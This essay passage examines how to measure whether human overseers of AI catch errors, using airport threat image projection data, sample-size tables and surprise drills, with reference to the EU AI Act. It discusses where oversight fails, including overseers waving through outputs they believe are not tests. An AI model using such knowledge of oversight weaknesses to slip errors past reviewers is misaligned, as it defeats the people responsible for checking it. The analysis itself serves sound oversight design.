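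The Commission now has to write guidelines on Article 26 as well as Article 14, and it could use them to say what counts as evidence of competence. If it doesn't, courts may have to decide after an accident, as the French judges did when they convicted Airbus and Air France in 2026.

### Does a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Some researchers think that better definitions would not solve the problem. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect. Green argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

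Much of the evidence from AI supports him, including the experiments with heart sounds and with a planted dangerous command. But his claim is too broad if it covers all human oversight, because whether people can do the job depends a great deal on what it involves. People catch failures well when monitoring is their only task, and pilots deal with malfunctions all the time.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They share Green's worry that oversight can create an illusion of control, but they treat oversight as something to design and measure. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having someone in the post isn't enough.

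Several people share the work of supervising an AI. A radiologist can correct an AI's report on one patient but may never see that the AI has become less accurate over thousands of patients. A developer can see that decline and retrain the system, and a compliance officer can insist on the retraining. These people need different skills, so a single certificate in "AI oversight" would make little sense.

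The definition is sound but hard to apply, because severe harms are rare and a deployer could wait years to learn whether its overseers prevent any. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to four cases, which were hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is useful, but they did not measure whether anyone caught more errors afterwards. They acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

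Other researchers put less weight on the individual. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford who also worked on the Dagstuhl framework, has argued for "institutionalised distrust", in which institutions check overseers rather than presume they do their job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly. An exam mainly tests knowledge. The operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had passed her tests and could have braked at any time, so by these criteria she failed on the last two conditions. Those depend heavily on how an employer organises and supervises the work.

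Faas and colleagues' workshops show how the job can be too hard for a competent person. They gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, and training would not have given them more time. The workshops collected opinions rather than error rates.

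Green and the Dagstuhl group disagree less about the evidence than about what to do while it is missing. Green would keep a system out of use until someone shows that people can oversee it, whereas the AI Act lets a deployer start using the system once it has assigned an overseer it considers competent. Both approaches need a way to measure whether overseers catch errors.

### False weapons in real luggage

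Airports have measured something similar for decades with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the bag as suspicious, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener has to check the bag again without it. The system also reveals any artificial threat the screener misses. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often made similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

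In the largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. The threats appeared in about 2.9% of cabin bags. They wanted to know how many planted threats it takes to tell a good screener from a bad one, given that some images are much harder than others.

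Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. It took about 100 planted threats per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Experts recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 planted threats per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when more than 80% of the screeners had seen fewer. The number rose because nearly everyone was scoring well by then, and small differences are hard to measure. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already advised pooling a lot of data before judging anyone.

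The scores also predicted how well screeners caught real prohibited items, which matters more. The airport regularly sent people through security with such items, and screeners caught 79% of those hidden in baggage in the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing, which for an average test means a catch rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. Planted threats therefore measure a real skill, but screeners caught a larger share of them than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of smugglers.

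One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, which made it easier to find. They estimated that without such flaws the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but an employer who plants errors in an AI's output should expect the same problem, because an invented mistake may be easier to spot than one the AI would make.

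### Do planted errors make people more careful?

In theory, planted threats should also improve detection, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. For the illustrative screener in the section on vigilance, weapons and harmless bags score three standard deviations apart on average. If one bag in 10,000 contained a real weapon, and the screener minimised errors, they would miss 94% of the real weapons. If 2.9% of bags contained planted weapons that looked just like real ones, the same screener would miss only 37%, but would raise about four false alarms per 1,000 harmless bags.

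The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the theory. Screeners at Buser and colleagues' airport detected a larger share of planted threats over the four years, but they may have learned to recognise the images, because the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. The similar attempt in breast screening, described earlier, was also disappointing. An employer can therefore justify planting errors as a measurement, but should not assume that it also keeps people alert.

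Planted tests may do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners might assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI might see a strange output, learn that it is not a test and let it through.

Bainbridge raised a different objection in 1983. She accepted that artificial signals can help people stay vigilant, but thought it would be a mistake to add artificial computer failures, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 outputs, and the employer plants errors in ten more. The overseer now sees eleven times as many errors as the AI makes. If they conclude that the AI is unreliable, they may start to overrule it when it is right.

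Airports address this by revealing each planted threat immediately, so that the screener doesn't blame the passenger or the machine. People who supervise AI could likewise ignore planted errors when judging the AI if they were told immediately which ones were planted. This should deal with most of Bainbridge's objection, but only if the employer never delays the disclosure. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who supervise AI. Ten of every eleven errors would still be planted, so overseers might come to assume that any error is probably a test. They should be required to respond to real and planted errors in the same way.

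### How many errors to plant

Suppose an employer wants to be 95% confident that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 60 planted errors without a miss, or exactly 59. But this test would fail many good people. Someone who really misses only 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. The employer can allow a few misses and still be 95% confident, but then has to plant more errors:

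| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing for someone who really misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% |

An overseer who reviews 100 outputs a day, with errors planted at the airport's rate of 2.9%, would encounter 234 planted errors in about 16 weeks. At one planted error a month, encountering even 59 would take almost five years. The test is therefore practical for people who check a steady stream of loan decisions or medical images, but not for someone who makes two or three large decisions a week. The employer could pool a whole team's results, but that would hide how its weakest members performed.

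People may also be unable to meet a 5% limit. Airport screeners miss about 12% of planted threats, and specialists missed 30% of the cancers in one hospital's normal breast screening. If no competent person can pass the test, the results show that the system needs some other safeguard. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they start.

The miss rate is not enough, because an overseer who rejected everything would have a perfect score. The employer also has to include outputs it knows are correct and count how often the overseer rejects them. The airport's system could not do this properly, because screeners reject many bags for harmless reasons such as a bottle of water. The result applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

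### Surprise drills and deadlines

Planted errors test whether an overseer notices a problem and rejects an output, while a drill can test the rest of the response. An employer could have an AI agent appear to start deleting customer records in a sealed copy of the company's system, then check whether the overseer finds the stop control, has permission to use it and knows whom to call. The drill should be unannounced, because pilots handled familiar emergencies noticeably worse when they had no warning.

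Drills are too expensive to run often enough to score each person. The baggage tests that Buser and colleagues analysed at one airport averaged only about 2.5 per screener over four years. Three drills can't distinguish an overseer who fails 5% of the time from one who fails 20% of the time, since the weaker one would pass all three about half the time. Drills are better for finding faults in the organisation, such as a stop button that needs a password only the night manager has.

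Where time matters, the employer should count a late response as a miss and ignore the average response time. If nine responses take 4 seconds and one takes 34, the average is 7 seconds, which is within a 10-second limit even though one response in ten was late. To show that fewer than 5% of responses are late, an employer needs the same number of trials as in the table above.

Some AI systems act faster than anyone can respond, and testing their supervisors would only confirm this. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and suggest limiting what the agents can do before they are deployed. The people who set those limits need to be competent in design and risk assessment rather than in watching a screen.

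### What employers make public

Outsiders have little evidence of how well a company's overseers perform, because Articles 4, 14 and 26 do not require the company to publish test results. The EU maintains a public repository of what organisations do to improve AI literacy, compiled from two surveys, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. A description of a course can help another company design its own, but it doesn't show whether the people who took it catch more errors.

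Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is closer to what outsiders need, but its subjects were hired testers, not the staff who review Anthropic's own models. The NTSB's report on Herzberg's death gives details of Uber's three-week course and how rarely its managers checked on operators, but regulators should be able to get such information before someone dies.

### When the model changes

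A reactor operator's licence covers one plant, and the operator must keep up with changes to its design. An AI provider can replace the model behind a product several times a year, and each new model may make different mistakes. An overseer who needed 16 weeks to complete the test of 234 planted errors might be supervising a different model by the end. The AI Act does not require overseers to be retested when the model changes. The crew of the *John S. McCain* had also qualified without having to show that they could transfer control on the ship's new console.

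Fully retesting overseers after every update would be impractical, and most updates probably don't require it. A deployer could instead give overseers a short test when it introduces a new model, using planted errors of the kinds the model is known to make, and repeat the full test only if they do noticeably worse than before.

Small companies could not easily create such tests, but the provider could, since it hears about failures from all its customers. Under the 2026 amendments, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider already generally has to tell it about known limitations and failure modes. Requiring providers to tell everyone who deploys a high-risk system, and to supply a library of examples to plant, would cost them little. It would also address the slow sharing of information for which the French court blamed Airbus.
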